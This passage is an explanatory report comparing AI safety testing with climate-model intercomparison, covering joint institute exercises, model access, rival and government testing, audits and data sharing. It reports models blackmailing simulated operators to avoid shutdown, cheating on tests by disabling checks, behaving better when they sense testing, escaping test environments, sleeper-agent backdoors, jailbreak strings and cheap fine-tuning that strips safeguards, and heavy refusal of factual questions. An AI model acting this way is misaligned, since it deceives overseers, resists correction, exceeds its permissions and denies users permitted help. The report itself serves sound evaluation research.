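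On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain's 94.8% and the United States' 96.4%. The three teams had used the same general method, and two had given the model the same worked examples. When they shared their code and logs, they found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%, which reduced the largest gap between teams from 6.5 points to 1.6.

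On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. All three scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would see, and the American one to what the model can do.

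The mathematics result is more worrying for anyone who reads safety reports. Three competent government teams ran the same easy test, which had clear right answers, and their results differed by more than many published gaps between rival models. They found the cause only because they shared their code with one another.

### Ten languages and two graders

The second exercise, in February 2025, was much larger. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The United States helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives an early summary. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the language tests in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

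The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the models in every language. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages then checked the grades.

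The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. Japan also ran its own tests, in which such tricks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Since Singapore ran nearly all the tests, this exercise resembles a single column of the invented table. However, people and an automated grader judged the same answers, so the exercise also measured how much the results depend on the grader. The automated grader's judgments differed from people's on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they differed on 5% or less.

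In one Japanese test, people judged 81 of a model's 400 answers unacceptable, but the automated grader caught only 41 of them. The failure rate was therefore about 20% or about 10%, depending on the grader. The automated grader never flagged an answer that people had accepted, so it is useful for a first pass, but it missed too many unacceptable answers to be safe as the only judge. Across the languages, its most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

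The human graders were also an imperfect standard. French and English graders sometimes disagreed about whether the instructions in similar answers were detailed enough to act on. One person did all the grading in Telugu. In the Japanese tests, the graders could see which model had written an answer and the automated grader's decision, and the Japanese team recommended hiding both in future.

Translation could also change the test. In one prompt, the English word "forge" became the Malay for "copy", which made the request much more innocent. Canadian graders pointed out that a question about pirating T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired. Vij and colleagues still attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. But their main results come from a single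 run in each language, after a few trial runs gave consistent results.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and on a large set of questions that France had developed. This time the teams agreed on their prompts beforehand, which they found saved a good deal of time later.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (17 July 2025) explains that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

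Singapore led tests of how agents handle fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the two models behaved safely in only about 40% of cases in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Some results in the earlier chat tests had reached 99%, but the models and topics were also different, so the comparison only hints that agents are harder to make safe.

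The two automated graders did worse than before, disagreeing with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, mostly because they were too lenient. An agent produces a long record of actions, and a grader that looks mainly at the outcome can miss an unsafe action along the way.

The British-led cybersecurity tests came closest to a full table. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-source models, first with the same settings and then with one setting changed at a time. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success and hardly affected the other's. The simple sum would not capture this, because the effect of the setting depends on the model. Doubling the amount of text the agents could produce made almost no difference.

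Faults in the test environment were more troublesome. The models ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the success rates, and a reader who saw only the final scores would have blamed the models.

### Who did the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to identify what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. There is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them.

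Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own methods. Adan and colleagues cannot tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles, but argue that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead some part of the work.

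This matters for both fairness and the quality of the measurements. If one of ten institutes runs all the models, the exercise is not an inter-laboratory test. Translators and graders improve the test, but only another team with its own code and computers can discover that the first team's software was cutting answers short. In CMIP, by contrast, a centre joins by running the compulsory experiments itself.

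The exercises changed how the institutes work. Confusion over settings in the first exercise led them to agree on prompts in the second, and in the third the cybersecurity teams ran each task ten times. The exercises probably had less influence on companies. In the second and third, the institutes did not reveal which model had received which score, so no developer had to explain a bad result.

Adan and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they had found no published joint exercise after the third. CMIP became influential partly because modellers expected another round. But companies and funders cannot plan much around three exercises in nine months followed by more than a year without one.

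### Best practice without a common test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in 2026, at about the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document is for outside organisations that test AI models for businesses and governments. It covers tests with automated grading, mainly those that measure what a model can do.

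The document answers the question that the reading test raised in 2024. Testers who compare models should always grade the answers the same way. They should also use the same prompt if they want to know how well that particular prompt works. If they want to know what each model is capable of, they may need to find the prompt that suits it best.

A tester who keeps adjusting prompts may end up fitting them to the particular questions in the test. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Testers first explore with perhaps two to five questions, then adjust their prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final measurement. They should also keep full logs, record every setting, and check the automated grader against human judgement on a sample of answers.

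This advice is sensible, and the earlier exercises show why it was needed. But it excludes agents, tests of safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it leaves out most of what the second and third exercises measured. The Network mentions guidance published elsewhere on some of these subjects. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to work on agents next.

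The document also lets evaluators choose their own tests. Two organisations could follow every recommendation and still produce results that can't be compared, because one tested chemistry and the other programming. CMIP instead began with a few experiments that everyone had to run. The Network could build a similar core set from the tasks it has already translated and tried out, but it would have to decide which ones to keep and persuade companies to let testers run them on new models.

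### No observed record

Even with a perfect core set of tests, AI testers would lack some things that climate modellers take for granted, most importantly an observed record. A climate centre can simulate the years up to 2021 and compare the result with measurements. Some CMIP6 models simulated more warming than was observed over the historical period, which was one reason the IPCC drew on several kinds of evidence for its estimates of future warming instead of relying mainly on the range of the models.

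Many of the CMIP6 models with improbably high climate sensitivity match observations very well in other respects, so a good match with the past does not guarantee a good forecast. But comparing models with observations can expose an error that all the models share.

Some AI tests have clear outcomes, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or whether an agent gets into the test network. Many safety questions don't. People can agree that a model's reply looks dangerous without knowing whether it would have helped anyone commit a crime, and tests for deception can't be checked against deceptions that haven't happened yet.

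The remedies in the Network's document are partial. Testers should define what they want to measure before they start, explain why their tasks are a fair sample of it, and test under conditions that resemble real use. They should also consider measuring how well people do on the same tasks, so that a model's score of 10% can be compared with a human score. Logs of how models behave in ordinary use would be closer to an observed record, but AI companies own most of them.

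### Models that change

A climate centre documents which version of its model it used, and anyone can return to the published output years later. But an AI model may change while its name stays the same. Companies that host a model can compress it to save money, reduce the amount of text it can take in, or misconfigure the software around it, so two companies may offer supposedly the same model with noticeably different abilities.

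The Network advises testers to record the version, the host and all the settings. They should also run a few questions first and compare the scores with published ones. If the scores differ widely, testers should find out why before continuing. This check will catch a badly damaged model but could easily miss a small change.

Downloading an open-weight model is more reliable because it gives the tester a fixed copy. The models in the first two exercises had this advantage. Testers still have to repeat the test, because identical questions can produce different answers even when the randomness is set to zero. They also learn little about the strongest closed models from testing an open-weight one.

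### Tests that models have seen

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a published test. A model that has seen them will score higher than it would on new questions of the same difficulty. Climate modellers have a milder form of this problem, since they tune their models with some knowledge of the past climate. But they get new observations to test against as time passes, whereas someone has to write new questions for AI models. CMIP7, for example, can compare models with seven more years of observations than CMIP6 had.

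Someone has to write new AI tests. The Network suggests keeping the questions or the answers private, and the second exercise partly did this by using cybersecurity questions that France had developed for internal use. But outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes. A joint programme could publish old questions once it had replaced them, though it would then have to keep paying for new ones indefinitely.

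Models have also cheated during tests by searching for the answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, and disabling the checks they were supposed to pass. The document recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it, isolating the test environment, and using another AI model to search the logs for cheating. Testers should check that second model against human readers, as they should any automated grader.

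### Models that notice the test

Unlike a climate model in CMIP, an AI model may behave better if something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Apollo Research had this difficulty with Claude.

The third exercise led the institutes to recommend more realistic tasks and tools, which would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The Network also tells testers to read the logs, report the scores together with any remarks the model made about being tested, and discuss how this awareness might have affected the scores. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the Network regards measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

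Adding more testers would not help if a model recognises all their tests and behaves well in each, because the testers would agree closely on a failure rate that is too low. A joint programme could look for this problem by giving a model the same task in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one, and comparing its behaviour. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model might have recognised both as tests.

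## Getting access to models owned by private companies

AI companies can refuse to hand over their models, but CMIP doesn't ask climate centres to hand over theirs. Each centre runs the experiments itself and publishes the output and a description of its model. It can keep the source code private. For example, Britain's Met Office shares the code of its Unified Model only with licensed partners, and climate models built on it still take part in CMIP.

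An AI company could join a common test on the same terms. The organisers would send it the tasks, and the company would run them on its own model and publish the answers, logs and settings. Nobody outside the company would need to see the weights, so private ownership alone doesn't rule out comparison. It is harder to say whether anyone should believe a company's results about its own product, and why the company would make the effort.

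### Checking a company's own results

A climate centre has little to gain from making its model look better than it is, and outsiders would probably notice, because they study the output closely and compare it with observations. An AI company, however, sells its model, and a low failure rate helps to sell it. The company can report a low rate without lying, for example by running a test five times and publishing the best run, choosing a lenient grader, or training the model on questions very like the ones in the test.

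If companies published their models' test answers, outsiders could at least grade them all in the same way. They could also repeat part of the test on any model already on sale. Suppose a company reports that its model fulfils 2% of dangerous requests. A tester who repeats 500 of those requests would expect the model to fulfil about 10, give or take 3 or so by chance. If it fulfils 25, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the company should explain it.

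Even this check needs some cooperation. A company may suspend an ordinary account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests, and the public version of a model may have filters that the company switched off for its own test. A programme would have to agree with each company on which version to measure and get permission for its testers to send such requests. Both are smaller concessions than giving access to the weights.

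### What each kind of research needs

A comparison of this kind requires only ordinary use of the model. Other safety research needs more.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Research that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send prompts and read the replies | Most evaluations, and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Finding out whether more training removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities |
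| Internal activations | Read or change the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer | Most interpretability research |
| Weights | Copy the model, run it anywhere and alter it freely | Making safeguards that survive tampering, and repeating an experiment exactly |
| Training records | Examine the training data, the rewards and earlier versions of the model | Tracing where a bad tendency came from, and checking whether the model has seen a test |

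Fine-tuning can undo a lot of safety work. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The training cost less than 20 cents, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. A tester who could only send prompts would have missed this weakness.

Activations are particularly useful for studying models that notice when they are being tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers searched the model's activations for patterns associated with recognising an artificial situation. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model behaved worse in some tests. An outsider who can only read a model's replies has to guess how much of its good behaviour depends on such recognition.

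A company can sometimes give outside researchers the benefits of deeper access by running their analyses for them. The researchers write the analysis, and the company's staff run it on the model and send back only the results. This protects the weights, but it takes up the time of safety staff, who are scarce, and a researcher who finds something odd has to ask the company to run a follow-up.

### Research on open-weight models

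Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking its developer. The licence may set conditions, but the researcher gets everything in the table except the training records, which developers usually keep private. A programme could run a whole comparison on such models without any company's help, and the institutes in the Network relied on them for the same reason.

Open-weight models trail the strongest closed models by some months. A delay that short would hardly matter in climate science, but AI companies may release a new frontier model or two in that time. Some problems may not exist yet in the weaker model. For example, researchers can't learn much about containing a model that is skilled at hacking by studying one that is bad at it. A downloaded copy also lacks the filters and monitoring that a company puts around the model it hosts, so researchers can't use it to test those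 protections.

Results from open-weight models carry over unevenly to closed ones. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that made a model answer dangerous requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers had to test the closed models to find out which shared the weakness.

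### Rivals as testers

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Each company turned off some of its outer safeguards for the other's testers. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published the results in August.

Anthropic put the models into invented situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with crimes, protect themselves from replacement or undermine human oversight. It judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

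OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to trick them. In tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused much less often but made up more answers.

Neither company simply favoured its own models, which makes the results more credible. But the companies used different tests, so the exercise amounted to two separate model intercomparisons and does not show whether Anthropic is a stricter tester than OpenAI. Anthropic also warned that an exact comparison was unfair because it knew its own models much better than OpenAI's.

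The arrangement depended on goodwill between competitors. Shortly before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached a more formal agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, reports that the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through the developer API, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

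The talks reached the contract stage, but the companies then dropped the deal, and their reasons are not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a piece for investors, suggests several possible reasons. A rival would learn where a model's protections fail. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. And if a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing, the warning could later be used in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said the liability in that case "would be enormous".

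Fear of liability seems the most plausible of these explanations. Any paying customer can already probe a commercial model for weak points, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation. A written warning from an expert competitor would have been new, and it would have looked bad in court. An international programme would face the same problem, because a warning from a neutral body would look just as bad. Climate centres don't face it, since they are not sued when their models run too warm.

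Ehsan argues that a rule covering every company would remove the disadvantage of going first, and Musk's point about liability supports this. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies left to do the job could certify each other and put smaller competitors at a disadvantage without making anyone much safer. A programme with several independent testers would reduce that risk.

### Governments as testers

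Companies have given government institutes deeper access to their models than they have given their rivals. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. A year later both companies described some of the American and British institutes' work. OpenAI had given the British testers versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and had let them read the reasoning of its misuse-monitoring system. Anthropic had supplied several versions of its safeguards for testers to attack, as well as models with no safeguards.

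The testing led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their systems. The American institute found an attack that took control of the computer OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Government testers also found a general method for getting past Anthropic's safeguards, and the company redesigned part of the system in response.

Companies probably trust an institute with more access because it does not sell a competing model and can bring in people who know about weapons or spying and are used to keeping secrets. However, the testers report much of what they learn privately to the company, so other researchers can't compare results across companies.

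Companies also grant access voluntarily. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June order under which American security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release, so a company that dislikes the findings can release its model anyway and decline to share the next one.

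### The White House accord and its auditors

The most recent promise of outside checks came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

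- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, in training as well as in use;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which hears from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

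It had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

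An auditor under the accord has to find out whether a company's controls work, not how its model compares with others. If each company hires its own auditor, the results will also be hard to compare, as in the invented example where each company tested only its own model. A coordinating programme could help at little cost by asking every auditor to run a few common tests on both the company's model and a shared open-weight model.

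The companies also choose and pay the people who check them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied the same problem in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Normally each factory hired the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they checked then polluted less.

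The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to worry about auditors who depend on AI companies for their next contract, although software is harder to measure than smoke and AI companies have reputations to protect that a factory may lack. Running a common fund to pay auditors would be a natural task for an international programme if the companies agreed to give up the choice of auditor, but the accord contains no such request.

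### Why a company would take part

Besides the link to the IPCC, a climate centre has a financial reason to join CMIP, because a government that pays for a national model wants it included. An unusual model may be scientifically interesting, and the centre is unlikely to lose its funding over it.

An AI company has more to lose from a bad result and weaker reasons to join. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that companies spend too little on preparing for failures that affect everyone because the benefits are spread widely, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or limits a product. Vague commitments also leave a company room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. Joint testing has the same problem, since everyone gains from better tests but a bad score harms only the company that receives it.

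Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments with a game in which players must collectively pay enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even though the players understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI companies disagree about where serious danger begins, so each has reason to doubt that the others will do their part.

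Law is the clearest way to give companies a reason to grant access. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models in most cases. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model. Neither requires companies to join a common international test, but a company that has to arrange outside testing anyway might prefer a test that several governments accept.

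Customers could have a similar effect. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy a lot of AI, and Ehsan expects them to pay for outside validation once a regulator requires it. Mengesha suggests rewarding companies that file good emergency plans, including with easier access to public computing power and government contracts. Governments could offer the same rewards for joint testing. The programme itself would have little to offer, so it would have to rely on governments to supply the incentive, as TEAMx relied on national funders for money.

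Companies also care about their reputation, especially after an accident. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments. Developers watch each other too. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's safety policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without those safeguards. A company with that rule has an interest in tests that show what its rivals are doing, though the results might also give it a reason to lower its own.

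Some companies would rather set up the body themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards organisation without government oversight by early 2027. This suggests they see some value in common standards, at least in those they write themselves.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that cooperate on safety also risk breaking competition law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and improve its safety measures. He acknowledged that the government might need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

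Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued all four companies in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that the subscribers accuse the companies of an illegal deal that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down.

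The lawyers built the case from public statements. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They treat a later statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company did not need to wait for an exemption, as proof of intent. They are seeking damages of three times the subscribers' losses.

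The companies did not immediately comment on the suit when the Associated Press asked. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that by early October no court had allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had already said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. Huamani reports that Trump had also rejected the calls for regulation.

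Agreeing on a common test is quite different from agreeing to slow down. The companies would still compete, and might compete harder if customers could see whose model was safer. The legal risk would grow if the companies also agreed to delay any model that failed, or told each other their release dates while planning the tests. A programme could lower the risk by dealing with each company separately and leaving release decisions to the company or a regulator.

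American law already gives joint research some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, a court must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against the harm to competition. Partners who have notified the authorities are liable only for actual damages, instead of triple damages. A testing programme could probably qualify if it kept to research. The suit may still make company lawyers cautious, because it used a request for legal clarity as evidence.

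### Models that never go on sale

Even a programme that solved all these problems might test the wrong models. A company has its newest model for a while before selling it, and no rule obliges the company to sell it at all. The company could keep its strongest model for its own staff because it considers the model too dangerous to release or gains more from using it privately.

If companies keep some models unreleased, a shared test of released models would give a misleading picture. Companies decide what to release partly by how safe it seems, so the published results could improve every year while the unreleased models became harder to control. Outsiders would also lose their simplest check on a company's honesty, which is to repeat its tests, because they couldn't use those models.

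Keeping a model inside the company does not prevent accidents. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own coding and research, where a fault could affect the models it builds next.

The cross-testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic would not have covered models that a company never intends to release. The June order on early access seems designed for models about to go on sale. The accord could reach further because its controls apply during training. An auditor could ask about a model that the company intends to keep internal, if the company's contract with the auditor allows it.

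A joint programme might be able to work through these auditors. Each company would run the common tests on its strongest internal model, the auditor would confirm that the company had run them properly, and the programme would receive only the scores and the date. Competitors and investors would still learn from these how far ahead the company was, so few companies would volunteer. The risk of accidents inside a company is a good reason to test internal models, but companies would probably run outsiders' tests on them only if a law or a large government contract required it.

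## Sharing results and data when some of them are dangerous or secret

AI safety researchers have nothing comparable to CMIP's free archive. They could build one with much the same technology, but some of its contents could help a criminal or a competitor.

### How climate scientists share data

Climate centres publish their output in a common file format called NetCDF. Each file contains a grid of numbers and a description of what they mean, and the centres have agreed on which names and units to use. Air temperature near the surface is always "tas", in kelvin. Rain and snow together are "pr", in kilograms per square metre per second. A centre may use different names inside its own model, but its staff convert the output before publishing it. A student can therefore write a program that calculates the average temperature of Africa from one model's output and run it on the output of all the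 others.

A WCRP project called obs4MIPs puts satellite records and other measurements into the same format, so the student's program can also show how far each model is from the real climate.

National computer centres store the files in a network called the Earth System Grid Federation. In the mid-2000s, modelling centres in the third phase of CMIP posted their output on hard disks to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which kept the whole collection of about 36 terabytes. The sixth phase produced roughly 500 times as much. Livermore now shares the work with computer centres in Germany, Britain, France, Australia and elsewhere. Each stores part of the collection, along with copies of popular data from the other centres, and users search a joint catalogue to find the nearest copy. Every dataset has a version number and a permanent identifier. When a modelling centre finds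 a mistake, it publishes a new version, and readers can check whether an older paper used the faulty one.

CMIP depends completely on the Federation, which in April 2026 still had no formal agreement with WCRP. CMIP's leaders asked for one, and the Joint Scientific Committee agreed to pursue a memorandum on how to govern and sustain the arrangement. CMIP's leaders also wondered whether they would need different infrastructure once some of their data came out continuously instead of in phases.

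The informal arrangement has lasted more than a decade because the computer centres and their national funders wanted the archive. Its weakness is that WCRP could do little if a funder stopped paying. An archive of harmless AI test results could probably start just as informally. But no company would hand over a working attack on its own model without a contract settling who could see it and who was liable for a leak.

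### Why openness cost climate science little

Weather services have exchanged observations since the nineteenth century because storms move from one country to another. The exchange continued through the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both took part in WMO's World Weather Watch. Climate scientists inherited this habit. Most of them also work for public laboratories or universities, which gain standing when other people use their data. The data also offers little opportunity for misuse, since a simulation of rainfall in 2080 does not help anyone commit a crime.

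Institutions still resisted sharing data when they could lose money by it. In the early 1990s some European weather services wanted to sell their observations, so WMO's members had to compromise. Since 1995 they have exchanged essential data freely and can put conditions on the rest. In 2011 the University of East Anglia published the thermometer records behind its global temperature series, but left out 19 Polish stations because Poland refused permission. It is not surprising that AI companies withhold much more than a government that withheld old thermometer readings.

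### What AI safety researchers could pool

Publishing safety research can do harm in four ways. Criminals may misuse it, a company may lose a trade secret, a future model may learn the answers to a test, or the research may also make AI models more powerful, an effect called capability spillover.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of spillover. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. It made models both safer and much more useful, so a government that had shared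 it with a rival would have given the rival both benefits.

The harm from publication depends a good deal on what researchers publish.

Test methods are usually the safest thing to share. A description of how to check an automated grader against human judgement helps every tester and gives an attacker almost nothing. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model are more sensitive, however, because developers can use them to improve their products. Detailed methods for testing safeguards can also serve as instructions for defeating them. Publishing the test questions mostly harms other testers, who then have to write new ones.

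Publishing results mostly harms the company that did badly. It may also help a criminal choose the model most likely to comply with harmful requests, although the criminal could find that out by trying several. A company's customers have good reason to know about a poor score, so an archive would need a rule that embarrassment alone does not justify secrecy.

Transcripts are the complete records of what a tester asked and what the model wrote and did. They are more useful than scores because other researchers can regrade them. In the first joint exercise, the institutes needed one another's logs to learn why their mathematics results differed. But transcripts are riskier to share. The transcript of a successful attack contains both the trick and the dangerous answer, and transcripts from ordinary use contain people's private information. A rival can also train a cheaper model on the reasoning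 in them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one reason. An archive could remove the dangerous passages, but then nobody else could check whether they were dangerous.

Researchers particularly lack records from ordinary use of AI systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists at a July meeting broadly agreed that more such data is needed, but saw obstacles to collecting it.

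If a company publishes a report of an incident, such as a model getting out of its test environment, other developers could look for the same fault before it causes a second accident. But publication may expose the company to lawsuits, and it may harm the organisation whose systems the model entered if the security hole is still open. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before it publishes anything. This works because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had the accident.

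Tools include software for running tests, monitoring agents and examining a model's internal computations. Many are already public, including Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which the institutes in the Network used in their first joint exercise. The main worry is that sharing tools could also help developers build more capable AI. For example, a program that sets an agent thousands of tasks and marks the results can be used both to test the agent and to train a better one. Publishing a safety filter carries a different risk, because attackers can practise against their own copy until they find a way past it.

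Researchers also train models to have a known fault, and call them "model organisms" after the mice and fruit flies biologists breed for experiments. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the fault. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data.

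Sharing models with deliberately added faults would partly make up for the lack of an observed record in tests for deception, because researchers who know a fault is there can measure how often a method finds it. A faulty version of a small open-weight model is unlikely to hurt anyone, but releasing a frontier model trained to sabotage its users' code would be dangerous and would require the company to give away its weights. Faults added on purpose may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so success on these models would not guarantee success on others.

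### What rival states could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that hostile governments have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

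Research on AI safety is seldom so easy to separate from the technology it protects. Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask four questions about any proposed cooperation:

- Would it make the most capable AI models even more capable?
- Would it help a rival to catch up or get ahead?
- Would it reveal secrets about another sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks?
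- Would it give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Examples | Main risks of cooperation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used, or what data went into it | Inspectors may see secret hardware, and a partner may build in a way to cheat | Less difficult |
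| Protocols | Safety frameworks, definitions of an incident, standards for protecting weights | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computers | A partner may use it to build more powerful or harmful AI | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities, joint attacks on safeguards | Testers may reveal how to get more out of a model, or what they know about weapons | More difficult |

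Bucknall and colleagues do not say whether verification is easier than protocols, or whether infrastructure is easier than evaluations. They do not think governments should avoid the two more difficult areas.

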